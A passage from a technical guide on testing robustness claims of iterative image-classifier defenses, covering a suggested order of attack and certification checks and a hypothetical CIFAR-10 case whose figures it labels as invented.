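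Strong contraction makes this test harder to use. If the loop maps all the sampled points to the same values, no last layer can separate them, and the procedure skips the image. If tiny differences remain, the new layer has to amplify them, which also enlarges the gradient. An attack could then pass the test but fail on the real defense because the defense's gradient underflows. A report on a looping defense should therefore give the share of skipped images and compare gradient sizes in the test network and the real defense.

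### An order for the tests

For a looping defense, it makes sense to begin with cheap checks that help to choose the later attacks:

1. **Check the numerics.** Use double precision and a loss based on the logit margin, and rescale the gradient during backpropagation. Confirm that accuracy collapses when the perturbation has no limit.
2. **Vary the loop count in the defense and in the gradient separately.** If accuracy depends mainly on the gradient's loop count, as it did with repeated JPEG, the attack is at fault.
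3. **Measure the spectra.** If they suggest separate basins, give decision-based attacks more of the budget than Square. If only off-manifold changes shrink, search along the manifold.
4. **Run gradient-free and transfer attacks.** Try them on an adversarially trained network too, where PGD should normally be stronger than SPSA. Count an image as broken if any attack breaks it.
5. **Run the planted-example test** on each of the main attacks.
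6. **Seek a certificate.** If a Lipschitz bound is too loose, randomized smoothing is an alternative. It classifies many noisy copies of the image and gives a probabilistic guarantee for the combined prediction, at the cost of perhaps 1,000 runs of the loop.

Attacks can also have bugs. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack produced perturbations ten times larger than allowed, because each stage measured its limit from the previous stage's output. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

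### A hypothetical case

Suppose a 40-step loop on CIFAR-10 has 88% accuracy on unaltered images, and its designers claim 71% at 8/255. All of the following results are invented:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| PGD through all 40 steps, as the designers ran it | 71% |
| The same attack in double precision with a margin loss | 66% |
| PGD on a five-step copy, tested on the 40-step defense | 34% |
| Square | 58% |
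| Transfer from the classifier without the loop | 45% |
| Decision-based attack | 24% |
| Images that survive every attack | 19% |
| Planted-example score, PGD through 40 steps | 0.30 |
| Planted-example score, decision-based attack | 0.97 |
| Share of images with a Lipschitz certificate | 0% |

Numerical problems account for only five points of accuracy. Shortening the gradient lowers accuracy by another 32 points although the defense hasn't changed, so the long gradient was misleading. If the spectral measurements also put the estimated distance to the boundary at 900, which is impossible for CIFAR-10 images, that points to separate basins, which would explain why Square does much worse than the decision-based attack.

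The claimed robust accuracy of 71% is false, whatever the reason the first attack failed, because attacks have broken all but 19% of the images. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 19%, since the remaining images are undecided. The decision-based attack did well on the planted-example test, which makes its failures more informative, but if the test had to skip a third of the images, it gives no evidence of how reliable the attack is on them. The certificate doesn't settle the remaining images because its Lipschitz constant has to be large enough to cover the steep edges between basins.

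If every attack had left accuracy at 66%, the defense would look much better, but 66% would still be only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. One successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, but proving the claim requires a certificate, however many attacks fail.
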